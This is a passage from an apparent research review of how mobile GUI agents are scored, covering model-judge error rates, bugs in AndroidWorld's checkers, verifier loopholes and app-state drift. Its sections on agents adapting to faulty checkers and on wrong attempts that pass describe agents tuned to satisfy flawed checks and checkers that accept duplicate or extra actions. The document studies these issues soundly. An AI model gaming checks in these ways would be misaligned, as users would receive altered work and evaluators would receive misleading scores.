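*A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 tasks for 20 popular apps and scores each attempt in two ways. One scorer is a program written for the task, which looks for certain elements on the screen or checks where the agent tapped. Like AndroidLab's checks, it depends on what the screen shows, so it may mark a successful attempt as failed if, for example, a pop-up covers the important element after the agent has finished.

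A model can also do the scoring. In the most thorough method, it works from a list of essential states, the conditions that an agent must bring about to complete the task. For a flight search on Booking.com, the list includes "Departure city is set to Beijing" and "Number of adults is set to 2". The model goes through the screenshots a few at a time and records which states it finds. The attempt succeeds if it finds them all, and the share found also gives partial credit.

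This method catches intermediate steps that the final screen doesn't show, but it records only that a state occurred at some point. If an agent set the number of adults to two and accidentally changed it back before searching, the judge would still find every state on the list.

Chai and colleagues compared three models' judgments with human judgments on 50 tasks. GPT-4o was right on 86%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 82% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 80%. The researchers estimate that a majority vote among the three would be right more than 92% of the time and call this conservative. That figure holds if the models err independently, since at least two would then be wrong on 7.9% of tasks. But models often fail on the same difficult attempts, and a vote helps less when they do.

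A later check found about 93% agreement between the judge and people, but most attempts had failed, which makes agreement easy. For the agent that used GPT-4o, the judge passed only 3.9% of attempts and agreed with people on 95.5%. A rule that failed every attempt might have agreed with people as often.

UI-TARS, the best agent, solved 34 of the 201 tasks when scored by the programs and 44 when scored by the model. AppAgent scored 9.9% and 14.0%. Both scorers agreed with people on 93.0% of UI-TARS's attempts, and the programs agreed with people slightly more often than the model did on AppAgent's. These results don't support the claim by Chai and colleagues that the model is closer to human judgment because the programs enforce conditions that are too strict. The programs were probably too strict about as often as the model was too lenient.

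### AndroidDaily and its judge, GRADE

*AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 350 tasks in 94 commercial apps, chosen by how much people use them. The team, from the Chinese AI company StepFun and two universities, ran every attempt on physical phones, with a person standing by to deal with problems such as the screen switching off. Each agent had one attempt per task, limited to 60 steps and 40 minutes.

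Some requests are deliberately vague, such as "play something funny", so the instruction alone isn't enough to judge success. Each task therefore has a three-part written guideline covering what the agent must do, how good its answer or post must be, and what it must not do. For example, an agent violates the third part if it pays for an order the user only wanted to preview, even if the result looks complete.

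The judge, GRADE, is a vision-language model that works in two stages. It first reads the screenshots one at a time and notes anything relevant, such as a price that appears on only one screen. It then compares these notes with the guideline. GRADE can fail an attempt because the agent never resolved an obstacle, even if everything else seems correct.

Sui and colleagues tested twelve models. The table shows six of them.

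| Model | All tasks | One app | Several apps | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% | 62.7% | 59.5% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.6% | 63.0% | 41.9% | 30.0 |
| Seed1.8 (ByteDance) | 46.3% | 48.9% | 36.5% | 7.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.3% | 47.1% | 24.3% | 7.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 21.6% | 25.5% | 7.4% | 25.6 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 9.7% | 12.0% | 1.4% | 2.6 |

The first three are general-purpose models, and the others were specially trained to operate screens. In ScopeAct's comparison, MAI-UI-8B solved 81.4% of AndroidWorld's easy tasks, so good results on an emulator with simple open-source apps didn't carry over. Sui and colleagues attribute much of the general-purpose models' lead to their recovering more often when a page loaded slowly or a pop-up appeared.

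#### Three failure patterns

Slow models tapped where a button had been before the screen changed. In one attempt, the agent chose a cinema from a list, but before it tapped, the app inserted an AI-written answer that pushed the list down. The tap opened something else, and the agent needed extra steps to get back. Slow agents also ran out of time on long tasks. Sui and colleagues report that this happened often on tasks with many conditions or apps, although at Gemini 3 Pro's average pace, 60 steps take 30 minutes, so only slower-than-average attempts could have hit the time limit.

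Models with special training were mostly faster, but they got stuck in loops. An agent would open a page, go back by mistake and open the page again, repeating this until it ran out of steps.

Models also read the screen less accurately when they worked as agents. One had to select pizza on a screen that offered none, and it tapped scrambled eggs with tomatoes. When the researchers asked it a plain question about the same picture, it correctly answered that there was no pizza. They suspect that the extra text in an agent's input, such as the list of permitted actions and the history of steps, causes the errors. This is plausible, but a single example can't establish it.

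### What the judge's errors do to a score

Sui and colleagues compared GRADE with people on 879 attempts, which annotators had reviewed in three rounds. The two agreed on 87.37%. They also published the counts behind that figure:

| | GRADE passed it | GRADE failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Real success | 188 | 25 |
| Real failure | 86 | 580 |

Only 213 of the attempts succeeded, so a rule that failed every attempt would have agreed with people 75.8% of the time. GRADE did better, but 86 of the 274 attempts it passed were failures. Its scores gave a success rate of 31% for this sample, when the true rate was 24%.

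The formula from the introduction, *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*, gives the effect on other scores. For GRADE, *a*, the share of failures that it passes, is 86/666, or 12.9%, and *b*, the share of successes that it rejects, is 25/213, or 11.7%. An agent that truly solves 20% of its tasks would then score

0.20 × 0.883 + 0.80 × 0.129 = 28.0%

and one that truly solves 80% would score 73.2%. The real gap of 60 points shrinks to 45.

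This calculation is possible only because the counts are public. When a team reports only agreement, readers have to assume how the errors divide, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. The next table shows the results for different divisions of GRADE's 111 errors, all with 87% agreement.

| How the errors divide | True 20% appears as | True 80% appears as |
|---|---|---|
| As counted | 28.0% | 73.2% |
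| 13% of successes and 13% of failures (assumed) | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| All errors are failures that the judge passed | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| All errors are successes that the judge rejected | 9.6% | 38.3% |

An even split happens to be close to the truth for GRADE, but there is no reason to expect that for other judges.

Running the formula backwards does not reliably correct the published scores, because GRADE's error rate differs between agents. The correction would raise Gemini 3 Flash from 62% to about 65% and lower UI-TARS-1.5 from 42% to 39%, but it assumes that GRADE passes 12.9% of every agent's failures. In that case even an agent that never succeeded would score 12.9%, and MAI-UI-8B scored 9.7%. GRADE must therefore pass fewer of that agent's failures, probably because a weak agent tends to stop somewhere obviously wrong. Since 12.9% is an average, GRADE must also pass a larger share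 of some other agents' failures. Such uneven errors can change a ranking, and Sui and colleagues give the counts only for all agents together.

*MobileGym* (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus to judge 148 attempts on real phones by two versions of a model, one before training and one after, and checked the verdicts by hand. The judge was wrong on 12 attempts (8.1%). None of these errors came from the 30 attempts at tasks that both versions failed in obvious ways. On the other 118, the judge was wrong on 11.9% of the trained version's attempts and 8.5% of the original's. The team attributes this gap to the trained version's longer and more complicated attempts, which are easier to misread. The gap is only two attempts, so it could also be due to luck. The team corrected the wrong verdicts before computing its results, but checking by hand would be much less feasible for thousands of attempts.

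The model inside the judge matters even more. When Sui and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-4o in GRADE, agreement fell to 65.6%, lower than a judge would get by failing every attempt, because GPT-4o passed 279 of the 666 failed attempts. With that judge, an agent that actually solves 20% of its tasks would score 51%. SPA-Bench also relied on GPT-4o, but its word search removes many failures first, and its tasks state more exactly what the agent has to do.

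People make these mistakes too. Sui and colleagues gave 100 visually ambiguous attempts to five people without special training. Without the guidelines, each person matched the reference verdicts on 49–60% of attempts, hardly better than guessing. With the guidelines, they matched on 56–67%, and GRADE matched on 73%. The reference verdicts came from repeated expert review, which few teams can do on a large scale.

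### Testing the judges on the same attempts

SPA-Bench, A3 and AndroidDaily each checked their judge on their own tasks and agents, so their agreement figures aren't comparable. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) ran several judges on the same 931 attempts, 53% of which had succeeded. The attempts came from four agents and six benchmarks, including SPA-Bench, A3 and AndroidWorld. Two to four graduate students labelled each attempt and settled disagreements by discussion.

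Wang and colleagues also built a deliberately simple judge, which receives the task, the actions and up to 48 reduced screenshots from the whole attempt. These are the shares of correct verdicts with three of the five models they tried:

| Judge | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-Bench, without the word search | 90.6% | 89.8% | 84.7% |
| A3, final screen only | 76.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
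| A3, essential states | 78.1% | 83.7% | 81.3% |
| Simple judge | 90.8% | 90.9% | 86.0% |

A3's essential states did no better than its final-screen check with Gemini 3 Flash and only slightly better with the other two models. Both methods did clearly worse here than the 93% that Chai and colleagues reported on attempts that had mostly failed. A model wrote the list of states for this comparison, which Chai and colleagues also allow, and no human reviewed it. SPA-Bench's judge was statistically tied with the simple judge on GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, but with GPT-5-mini it used about six times as much text and image input.

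Extra screenshots improved the judges' accuracy more than elaborate judging procedures did. When the simple judge received only the last screenshot, its accuracy with GPT-5-mini fell from 90.8% to 83.8%. Adding the list of on-screen elements made little difference in most settings.

The direction of the errors depended on which model was the judge. Wang and colleagues used two models as judges and studied the attempts that nearly every judging method scored wrongly. One model mostly rejected successes, while the other mostly passed failures. Two teams using the same benchmark and judging method could therefore get scores that err in opposite directions if they chose different judge models.

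Pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of attempts on average. If each student was right with probability *r* and they erred independently, they would agree with probability *r*² + (1 − *r*)², so *r* is about 94%. By that estimate, the best model judges are slightly less reliable than one careful person.

### The wrong mouse

*ProBench*, a 2026 conference paper by Yang, Wang and colleagues, illustrates what a judge misses if it receives only the final screen. Two agents are asked to buy the cheapest wireless mouse. One searches, sorts by price and buys the first result. The other skips sorting and buys a mouse at random. Both finish on a purchase page that shows a wireless mouse, so the judge passes both. The example is a diagram, not a recorded attempt, but the same error can occur whenever the deciding step leaves no trace on the final screen.

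Their remedy is to give the judge a description of each tap along with the final screenshot. A program writes the description from the accessibility tree, for example by naming the button the agent tapped. Alternatively, a model compares the screens before and after the tap and describes the change, which also works where the tree is incomplete.

Yang and colleagues tried this on 68 tasks in which the intermediate steps matter. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on 61 tasks (89.7%) with the program's descriptions and 64 (94.1%) with the model's. The paper doesn't give its accuracy on these tasks without any descriptions, so the size of the gain is unknown. The main results use the program's descriptions, although the judge was more accurate with the model's.

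Agents did worse on these tasks than on the 149 that can be judged from the final screen alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best agent, solved 27.9% of these tasks and 45.6% of the 149. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet solved none of either kind because they had to give raw coordinates, without numbered elements to choose from.

### The line in the wrong place

A judge can also misread the decisive screenshot. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at an AndroidWorld task in which the agent had to add "Hello, World!" to the top of a note in Markor. The agent opened the right note and typed the right words, but put them below the existing sentence about watering the plants, so AndroidWorld's checker marked the attempt as failed.

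Two model judges, ZeroGUI and OS-Themis, passed the attempt. ZeroGUI takes a vote among several verdicts from the same model, while OS-Themis divides an attempt into milestones and makes about 15 model calls to check them. Xiong and colleagues conclude that both judges checked only whether the text was present, not its position. Yet both judges wrote that the new text was the first line, so they did evaluate its position, but incorrectly.

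Xiong and colleagues' own judge uses a two-part checklist. The general part depends on the type of task, such as creating or deleting something or answering a question. The specific part has at most two items taken from the instruction, in this case that the new text must come before everything else in the note. With the full checklist, the judge correctly marked the attempt as a failure. With only the general part, it passed the attempt because the words were visible. With only the specific part, it still misread the order of the lines.

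The checklist method was modestly more accurate on average. Across 1,409 attempts on phones, computers and websites, with eight models as the judge, it was right on 86.7%, compared with 85.0% for ZeroGUI and 82.7% for OS-Themis. On the phone attempts alone, it was right on 86.6%, OS-Themis on 85.9% and ZeroGUI on 81.1%. With one model, Qwen3.6-27B, OS-Themis did better on phones than the checklist method, at 93.6% against 91.0%. The checklists also had an advantage on phones because Xiong and colleagues developed them partly from attempts at tasks in AndroidWorld, the source of the phone attempts.

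The judges also provided the rewards for training MAI-UI-8B with reinforcement learning on MobileWorld. The model solved 19.7% of the tasks before training, 23.9% after training with the checklist judge, and 22.2% to 23.1% after training with the three other judges. MobileWorld has 117 tasks of this kind, so the checklist judge led the next best by one task.

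## Errors in programmed checkers

In the Markor example, AndroidWorld's checker was right and two model judges were wrong. But a checker can also be wrong, because its programmer has to decide in advance what a correct result looks like in the phone's storage. In some of AndroidWorld's 116 templates, that decision was wrong or doesn't match the instruction.

Zhang's work on ScopeAct and the study of Minitap by Favreau and colleagues report most of the documented errors. Both tested agents that solve most of the benchmark. This makes checker errors easier to find, because a checker can only reject a correct result if the agent produces one, and a weak agent would fail many of these tasks.

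### Correct results that the checkers reject

Zhang lists five templates whose checkers reject valid results. Two of them are versions of the same brightness task and share one error.

| Task | What a correct attempt leaves on the phone | What the checker accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy expenses from a Markor note (`ExpenseAddMultipleFromMarkor`) | Each expense with its note as written in the file, ending in ". Reimbursable." | The same note without that ending |
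| Merge several notes (`MarkorMergeNotes`) | A file whose name ends in `.md`, which Markor adds by default | A file name without an ending |
| Save a recording under a given name (`AudioRecorderRecordAudioWithFileName`) | A file with the requested name, which already ends in `.m4a` | The requested name with a second `.m4a` |
| Set the brightness to maximum (`SystemBrightnessMax` and a variant) | Any stored value from 249 to 255, all of which Settings displays as 100% | Only 255 |

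In the expense task, the agent reads a list of transactions in a Markor file and enters some of them in Pro Expense. The set-up program marks the ones to enter by adding ". Reimbursable." to their notes. If the note for a lunch reads "With a client. Reimbursable.", an agent that copies it exactly fails, because the checker looks for "With a client". The agent has to guess that "Reimbursable" is a marker and not part of the note. Favreau and colleagues ran this task 24 times with the first version of Minitap and variants of it, and every run failed.

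In the recording task, if the instruction asks for `interview.m4a`, the checker adds the extension again and looks for `interview.m4a.m4a`, so an agent that saves the file under the requested name fails. The app probably adds `.m4a` itself, so an agent that carelessly types the full name, including the extension, would save the file with a doubled extension and pass. This may be why the first version of Minitap failed the task with one seed and solved it with another.

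In the brightness task, the agent may drag the slider almost to the end, see 100% and stop. If the stored value is 252, the checker fails the attempt even though Settings shows the brightness the user asked for.

### Two explanations for the brightness failures

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) gives a different reason for failures on the brightness task. PreAct saves the steps of a solved task as a small program and replays them the next time without calling a model. Li tested it on 15 AndroidWorld tasks. Three of them, BrowserDraw, SystemBrightnessMax and SystemWifiTurnOn, failed on every seed with both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

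Li blames the phone's interface. The drawing canvas doesn't appear in the accessibility tree, the brightness slider doesn't respond to the scroll action, and the Wi-Fi icon in the status bar is out of date. Li concludes that the three tasks "bound the benchmark, not the method".

That conclusion is too strong, because the final version of Minitap solved all three tasks in each of three runs, which Favreau and colleagues scored with AndroidWorld's original checkers. Li changed the model but kept the same agent, T3A, which works from the accessibility tree, so the repeated failures could come from either the benchmark or the agent. For the drawing task, the agent is the more likely cause. When Zhang removed ScopeAct's ability to tap outside the tree, most of the tasks it could no longer solve involved drawing or maps.

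For the brightness task, the value stored after a failed attempt could distinguish the two explanations. If the slider ignored every scroll, the value would be unchanged. If the agent reached 100% and the checker rejected it, the value would be between 249 and 254. A single adb command could read it, but Li doesn't report it. The first version of Minitap solved the task in one of two runs, which fits Zhang's explanation, since success would then depend on exactly where the slider stops. Both explanations could be right for different agents, because an agent that only scrolls may never move the slider.

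A wrongly failed task lowers the score more in a small test, by 6.7 percentage points on Li's 15 tasks compared with 0.9 on the full benchmark.

### Instructions that don't match the expected answer

Some checkers work as their programmers intended, but a reasonable reader of the instruction could arrive at a different answer.

`SimpleCalendarFirstEventAfterStartTime` asks for the first event after a given time, but with every seed the set-up program places the expected event exactly at that time. If the question is about the first event after 3 pm, the expected answer is the event that starts at 3 pm. An agent that reads "after" strictly will name a later event and fail. The first version of Minitap and its variants solved the task in 16 of 24 runs, though Favreau and colleagues don't say how many of the 8 failures came from the strict reading. Two other calendar tasks can ask for an upcoming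 event whose time has already passed, which the next section covers.

Other errors appear only with certain seeds. In `RecipeDeleteMultipleRecipesWithConstraint`, the agent must delete the recipes that use a certain ingredient. To find them, the checker searches the recipe directions for the ingredient, but it converts only the directions to lower case. If the ingredient were "Parmesan", for example, it would not match "parmesan" in the directions, and the checker would require no deletions. It would then fail an agent that deletes the right recipes and pass one that does nothing.

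Eight of the task's 120 ingredients begin with a capital letter. If every ingredient is equally likely to be selected, the error affects 6.7% of runs, and a team that uses three seeds has about a 19% chance of encountering it at least once. If a team always uses the same seed, the error affects either all of its runs or none. None of Favreau and colleagues' runs drew one of the eight ingredients.

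The exercise app OpenTracks has a similar problem with spelling. AndroidWorld's tasks label some activities "skate boarding", while others in the app are labeled "skateboarding". When asked how long the user spent skateboarding this week, an agent that adds up both spellings gets a different total from the checker. One of the 15 OpenTracks runs in the final test of Minitap used this wording, and the agent failed it. Favreau and colleagues describe the goal as ambiguous but still count the run as a failure.

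### When the agent's tools break the check

A correctly written checker can also return the wrong result when the agent's own software changes what the checker reads. This happened in the unsaved-contact task, `ContactsNewContactDraft`, whose checker reads the on-screen elements.

Minitap's agent operates the phone through a UI-automation server, a program that reads the screen and carries out taps. While the server runs, the accessibility tree that the checker reads is empty, so the task scored 0 whatever the agent did. This is probably because Android's automation interface switches off other accessibility services by default, although Favreau and colleagues don't say so. They changed the harness to refresh the environment before scoring and repeated every run of the task, including any that the change couldn't help.

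Li's agent passed the same task with all three seeds in one of the PreAct experiments. Anyone who compared it with Minitap without noticing the empty tree would conclude that Minitap can't fill in a contact form.

Checkers that read the screen also depend on the version of the app. In `ClockStopWatchPausedVerify`, the agent must leave the stopwatch paused, and the checker requires two elements labelled "Stopwatch". Favreau and colleagues ran most tasks on cloud emulators with Android 14, where the Clock app has only one such element, so all 24 runs failed. The team kept these failures in the results for the first version, then moved the task to AndroidWorld's standard emulator for the final test. They also moved two tasks that involve opening an app, because the checkers look for Google's clock app and a camera app, which the cloud emulators don't provide.

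These cases support Rawles and colleagues' preference for checking stored data.

### How much the errors change the scores

Zhang measured the effect of checker errors by scoring the same attempts with AndroidWorld's original checkers and with corrected ones. A corrected checker passes an attempt if either the original check or a new check for the task's template accepts it. For each of the eleven agents compared, the corrections changed between 0 and 12 of 348 results, or at most 3.4 percentage points.

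The published figures allow a fuller comparison for two of the agents:

| | ScopeAct | Minitap |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with the original checkers | 329 (94.5%) | 311 (89.4%) |
| Successes with the corrected checkers | 335 (96.3%) | 323 (92.8%) |
| Failures with the original checkers | 19 | 37 |
| Failures that were really successes | 6 | 12 |

The effect on the total is small because the five faulty templates account for only 15 of each agent's 348 attempts. But within those 15, the original checkers wrongly failed Minitap 12 times, and nearly a third of each agent's apparent failures were checker errors. For agents this strong, a developer who studies failed attempts to find weaknesses will spend much of the time on correct attempts.

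The errors also affected some agents more than others. The original checkers rejected at least 1.8% of ScopeAct's real successes and 3.7% of Minitap's, so the corrections narrowed ScopeAct's lead over Minitap, its strongest competitor, from 5.2 points to 3.4. Zhang built ScopeAct and also wrote the corrections, but they raised Minitap's score more.

The corrections to the checkers may have determined which agent came second. The third-place agent solved 318 tasks with the corrected checkers, and Zhang doesn't say how many of those the original checkers had rejected. If they rejected fewer than seven, that agent would have ranked above Minitap on the original scores.

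These rejection rates are still well below the 11.7% for GRADE, the model judge that scores AndroidDaily. But Zhang looked only for correct attempts that the checkers had rejected. The corrected checker can change a failure to a success but not the reverse, so the corrected scores include any wrong attempts that the original checkers passed.

#### Minitap's analysis of failures

Favreau and colleagues studied why 105 attempts by the single agent that preceded Minitap had failed. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were each given the task, the trajectory and the checker's result, and assigned a cause to each failure. They assigned the same cause to 69 attempts, and a member of the team decided the other 36.

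The team attributed 6 of the 105 failures (5.7%) to the environment or the checker. Four of these could come from two tasks, the expense task with its ". Reimbursable." marker and the stopwatch task. The single agent attempted every task twice, and neither of these two was ever solved under these conditions.

The share is much lower than the third in Zhang's data mainly because this agent was weaker. It solved only 41.7% of its tasks, so it had many real failures, and it probably failed some of the faulty templates before the checker's error could matter. The two studies are therefore consistent. As agents improve, they make fewer mistakes but the checkers' errors remain, so the checkers cause a growing share of the failures.

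The labels are also less reliable than a programmed comparison, since the models disagreed on about a third of the attempts. The team examined only failures, so it couldn't have found an attempt that the checker wrongly passed.

#### The highest score an honest agent can get

An agent would fail all five of Zhang's templates if it copied notes exactly, accepted Markor's default ending, saved the recording under the requested name and stopped the slider at 100% without reaching 255. It could then score at most 95.7%. If it also read "after 3 pm" strictly, it would fail a sixth template and could score at most 94.8%.

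The same errors may have lowered the human score. If the two engineers who did the tasks for Rawles and colleagues failed all five templates because of these errors, their correct score would be about 84% instead of 80.0%. That is an upper limit, because they may have passed some of the templates or failed them for other reasons.

### Agents that adapt to the faults

The final version of Minitap passed every AndroidWorld task in at least one of three runs under the original checkers, so it had to produce the results that the faulty checkers accept.

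Favreau and colleagues developed this version by running it on AndroidWorld tasks with other seeds and adding rules for the kinds of failure they saw. They state each rule in general terms and publish the list. Three of the rules match the checkers' faults closely:

| Rule in the final version | Checker that it satisfies | Possible result for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Leave selection markers out of copied records | The expense task, which rejects ". Reimbursable." | The agent removes words that the user wanted to keep |
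| Include an item exactly at a limit unless the goal says "strictly" | The calendar task, where "after 3 pm" includes 3 pm | The agent names the meeting that starts at 3 pm |
| If the goal gives a name with a file ending, type the ending as part of the name | The recording task, which accepts only a doubled `.m4a` | The file probably ends in `.m4a.m4a` |

The first version of Minitap never solved the expense task. The final version solved it in all three runs, and also solved the calendar and recording tasks every time. The team calls the rule about selection markers "borderline-general".

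These rules are defensible. Many people, for example, do mean "from 3 pm" when they say "after 3 pm". But part of the gain comes from learning what AndroidWorld's programmers meant, and that part wouldn't help a user with different habits. A model rewarded by such checkers during training could learn the same habits without anyone writing them down as rules.

Other teams change the benchmark instead of the agent. Midscene, a tool for automating user interfaces, has a published AndroidWorld score of 93.1% on the first attempt. Its developers say they first applied fixes to AndroidWorld to make its runs more stable. Fixing a benchmark that fails at random is reasonable, but the resulting score is for a slightly different test.

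Teams can also convert the same checker output into different scores. Six of the MobileMiniWoB++ web tasks can return a fraction instead of 0 or 1. AndroidWorld's own program records such a result as "not a number", while Favreau and colleagues count it as a failure. Fractions came up in 8 to 12 of the 184 attempts (4% to 7%) by each version of their agent.

### Wrong attempts that pass

Researchers know much less about failures that the checkers accept, partly because developers have little reason to investigate a success.

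There is one public case from AndroidWorld. Some trajectories that Minitap's developers had submitted to the benchmark's leaderboard by August 2025, and had labelled as successful, contained wrong actions. The examples were `MarkorCreateNoteFromClipboard`, in which the agent creates a note from copied text, and `BrowserMaze`, in which it navigates a maze on a web page. The developers soon corrected the label on the clipboard task. This is weak evidence against the checkers, since the mistake may have been in the developers' labels, and an agent that takes a wrong turn in a maze can still succeed by reaching the exit.

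PreAct runs each new program once from a clean start and saves it only if the benchmark's checker confirms the result. Li found that if the phone already held the right result from an earlier step, the checker could pass a program whose actions had no effect. PreAct therefore also requires the run to finish without an error.

Side effects are harder to rule out. As explained in the section on emulator tests, the published code for the text-message task checks only for a matching message, so an agent that also texted a stranger would pass. Some of AndroidWorld's checkers are stricter. The one for the recipe task fails an agent that deletes recipes it should have kept, though its error with capital letters makes this check fail correct work too. But checking the recipe database can't show whether the agent also changed a setting or deleted a photo.

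#### An audit of two other benchmarks

Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, systematically tested for this kind of error in two benchmarks that don't use phones. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps through commands, and in WorkArena, they fill in forms and place orders in the business software ServiceNow. Abrich deliberately introduced one mistake into a correct solution to each task, then used a separate check of the stored data to confirm whether the mistake had changed anything.

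The checkers rejected nearly all attempts with missing or incorrect work. AppWorld's checkers rejected all 168, and WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. Accepting the other 9 was harmless because the field that Abrich left empty already had the right value.

The checkers did worse on unrequested changes. In one AppWorld task, the agent asks coworkers on the payment app Venmo for their share of a dinner. Abrich sent one request twice, and the checker passed the attempt because it matched each request to a coworker but didn't count the requests. The same happened in a task that adds songs to a queue. Across 48 AppWorld tasks, repeating the last action created a real duplicate in 15, and the checkers missed 6. In WorkArena, all 36 valid attempts that filled in an extra field passed when the checker ran once, after the form had been submitted.

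Abrich repaired the two affected AppWorld checkers by adding one line to each to count the new records. The new versions rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct solutions.

Abrich chose the errors after reading the checkers' code, so these figures don't estimate how often real agents benefit from the loopholes. Of 17 earlier agent attempts at the affected tasks, 13 passed the original checkers, and all 13 also passed the stricter ones. But duplicates do occur in AppWorld's own test runs, where 29 failed attempts contained the same payment request twice.

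The same method would work for AndroidWorld. Judging by the benchmark's published code, its text-message checker would also pass an attempt that sent the right message twice.

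## App-state drift between runs

App-state drift is an unintended difference in app state or app version between runs that should be identical. It can make two runs of the same task end differently even when the checker is correct. This adds noise to scores, and it can favour one agent over another when they take turns on the same phone or attempt the same tasks months apart.

### What earlier tasks leave behind

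AndroidWorld sets up and cleans up each task, but some traces of earlier tasks remain. *AndroidFlux*, which uses AndroidWorld's tasks to test how agents recover from mistakes, gives cached data, permission dialogs and lists of recently used items as examples. A recording app usually asks for microphone access only once, so the first agent to open it must handle an extra dialog. File pickers and the app launcher put recent items first, so a file may be at the top of the list in one run and out of view in the next.

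AndroidFlux came across the effect of state left over from earlier runs when replaying 80 failed attempts. For each one, the harness repeated the recorded actions up to the agent's first mistake. No model chose actions during the replay, so any difference came from the phone. The phone failed to reach the original state in 15 cases (19%). A main cause was that the original attempts had run one after another, whereas each replay ran alone, so recently used apps appeared in different places. An agent that looks at the screen can often cope with an icon that has moved, so these differences would probably change fewer than 19% of results.

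Clean-up can cause drift too. Some AndroidWorld tasks clear the phone's storage, which also deletes the offline map of the navigation app OsmAnd. Later OsmAnd tasks on that phone run without the map unless the agent downloads it again, so an agent that gets these tasks early has an easier test than one that gets them late. Favreau and colleagues report that such a deletion preceded about 55 of 72 OsmAnd results in the cloud runs of Minitap, the five-agent system described earlier. They don't report how many of these attempts failed for lack of a map.

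Minitap's cloud emulators also had no root access, so the harness couldn't restore the saved state of six system apps, including Chrome, Contacts and Settings. The tasks reset the data in these apps, but their screen state carried over from one task to the next.

### Clocks, animations and busy computers

An emulator draws its screen independently of the harness. AndroidFlux notes that a screenshot can therefore show an unfinished animation or a page still waiting for the network, so two runs with the same starting state can give the model different screenshots.

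AndroidWorld's own set-up has the same kind of timing problem. For two text-message tasks, the set-up program creates contacts by filling in a form and tapping "Save" after a fixed one-second delay. If the form is still sliding into place, the tap can miss, and the agent then has to text someone who isn't in the phone's contacts. Favreau and colleagues checked the logs of all eight runs of these tasks and found that the necessary contacts existed each time, but the tap might miss on a slower computer.

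In two AndroidWorld calendar tasks, the agent must find the next upcoming event. The benchmark sets the clock to 15:34, but some seeds put that event at 00:00 the same day, so the checker's expected answer is an event that is already over. None of Minitap's runs drew a midnight start time. The clock also keeps running during an attempt, so an event at 16:00 is no longer upcoming if the agent takes half an hour to answer.

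Minitap's cloud emulators couldn't change their clocks, so the team moved 11 date-dependent tasks to physical phones and reworded 12 questions to give a full date instead of "tomorrow". The reworded questions are probably a little easier, since the agent no longer has to look up today's date.

Busy computers make all these delays longer. On one shared machine, the emulator took 20 to 40 seconds to answer requests for app data, while AndroidWorld normally times out after 10. Favreau and colleagues therefore re-ran 250 attempts from overloaded machines, following a rule they had set in advance. The result changed in 21 of them (8.4%), 14 from failure to success and 7 from success to failure. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

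The overload may not have caused even these 21 changes. In a separate control, the team ran 90 tasks at normal load to see whether the time of the run mattered, and success fell by 5.6 percentage points. The reported significance level (0.18) fits only one split, in which seven tasks went from success to failure and two went the other way. So nine of 90 results (10%) differed without any overload, about the same share as in the re-run.

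### Updates, accounts and changing content

Commercial apps change even when researchers do nothing. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows two cases in which the same task differed across devices or test dates. Search suggestions differed in one case, and the availability of a shopping cart differed in the other. Advertisements, pop-ups and recommendations vary in the same way.

Sui and colleagues describe the success rates from their own test, AndroidDaily, as a snapshot of when they ran it. They consider it meaningful to compare models tested in the same period. That is reasonable when an app update reaches every phone, but less certain during A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of an app, because two accounts can get different screens on the same day.

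Changes that earlier agents made to an account also persist. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test with 1,080 tasks in 80 live Chinese apps, gives the example of a task that turns on an app's "senior mode" and so changes its appearance for every later task. After each round of tests, the agent UI-TARS-1.5 tries to undo such changes by following detailed instructions for 255 reset tasks, such as emptying a shopping cart. People who checked the results found that more than 90% of the resets worked, but roughly 14 failed. Because the resets run only after a round ends, tasks within a round can still affect one another.

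Some actions, such as a daily sign-in, can't be undone. For these, the benchmark also accepts a screen that reads "Signed in today". This keeps the task possible for later agents, but they can pass just by opening the right page.

#### When an update breaks an agent's saved experience

App updates do the most harm to agents that reuse what they learned on an older version. *REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) measured this on nine AndroidWorld apps, using the version AndroidWorld installs and a later release of each. A small model attempted five tasks per app on the newer version. It succeeded 47.7% of the time with no saved experience, 37.6% with action sequences recorded on the old version, and about 93% with sequences recorded on the new version.

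The old sequences often failed without any visible error. In 62.2% of executions, the agent still found an element to act on at the step the update had broken, and noticed the mismatch only three steps later. Updates that moved elements lowered scores by 8.4 points on average, and those that added a dialog or a permission prompt lowered them by 12.7.

A typical update would probably do less damage, because the researchers chose releases that changed something along a recorded path. AppAgent's notes may also be less fragile than recorded sequences, since the model looks at the screen before acting on them.

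### The same test, four times

The AndroidFlux team measured how much scores vary under tightly controlled conditions by running six models four times each on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks. Every run used the same Docker image (a packaged copy of the software), emulator snapshot, app versions, task list and seeds. The last column gives the team's result for each model on an emulator outside Docker.

| Model | Tasks solved in four Docker runs | Spread in points | Tasks solved on the other emulator |
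|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 46, 46, 46, 47 | 0.9 | 55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66, 61, 60, 63 | 5.2 | 56 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 0 | 71 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 73, 71, 68, 71 | 4.3 | 70 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 74, 74, 74, 74 | 0 | 82 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 77, 74, 76, 79 | 4.3 | 81 |

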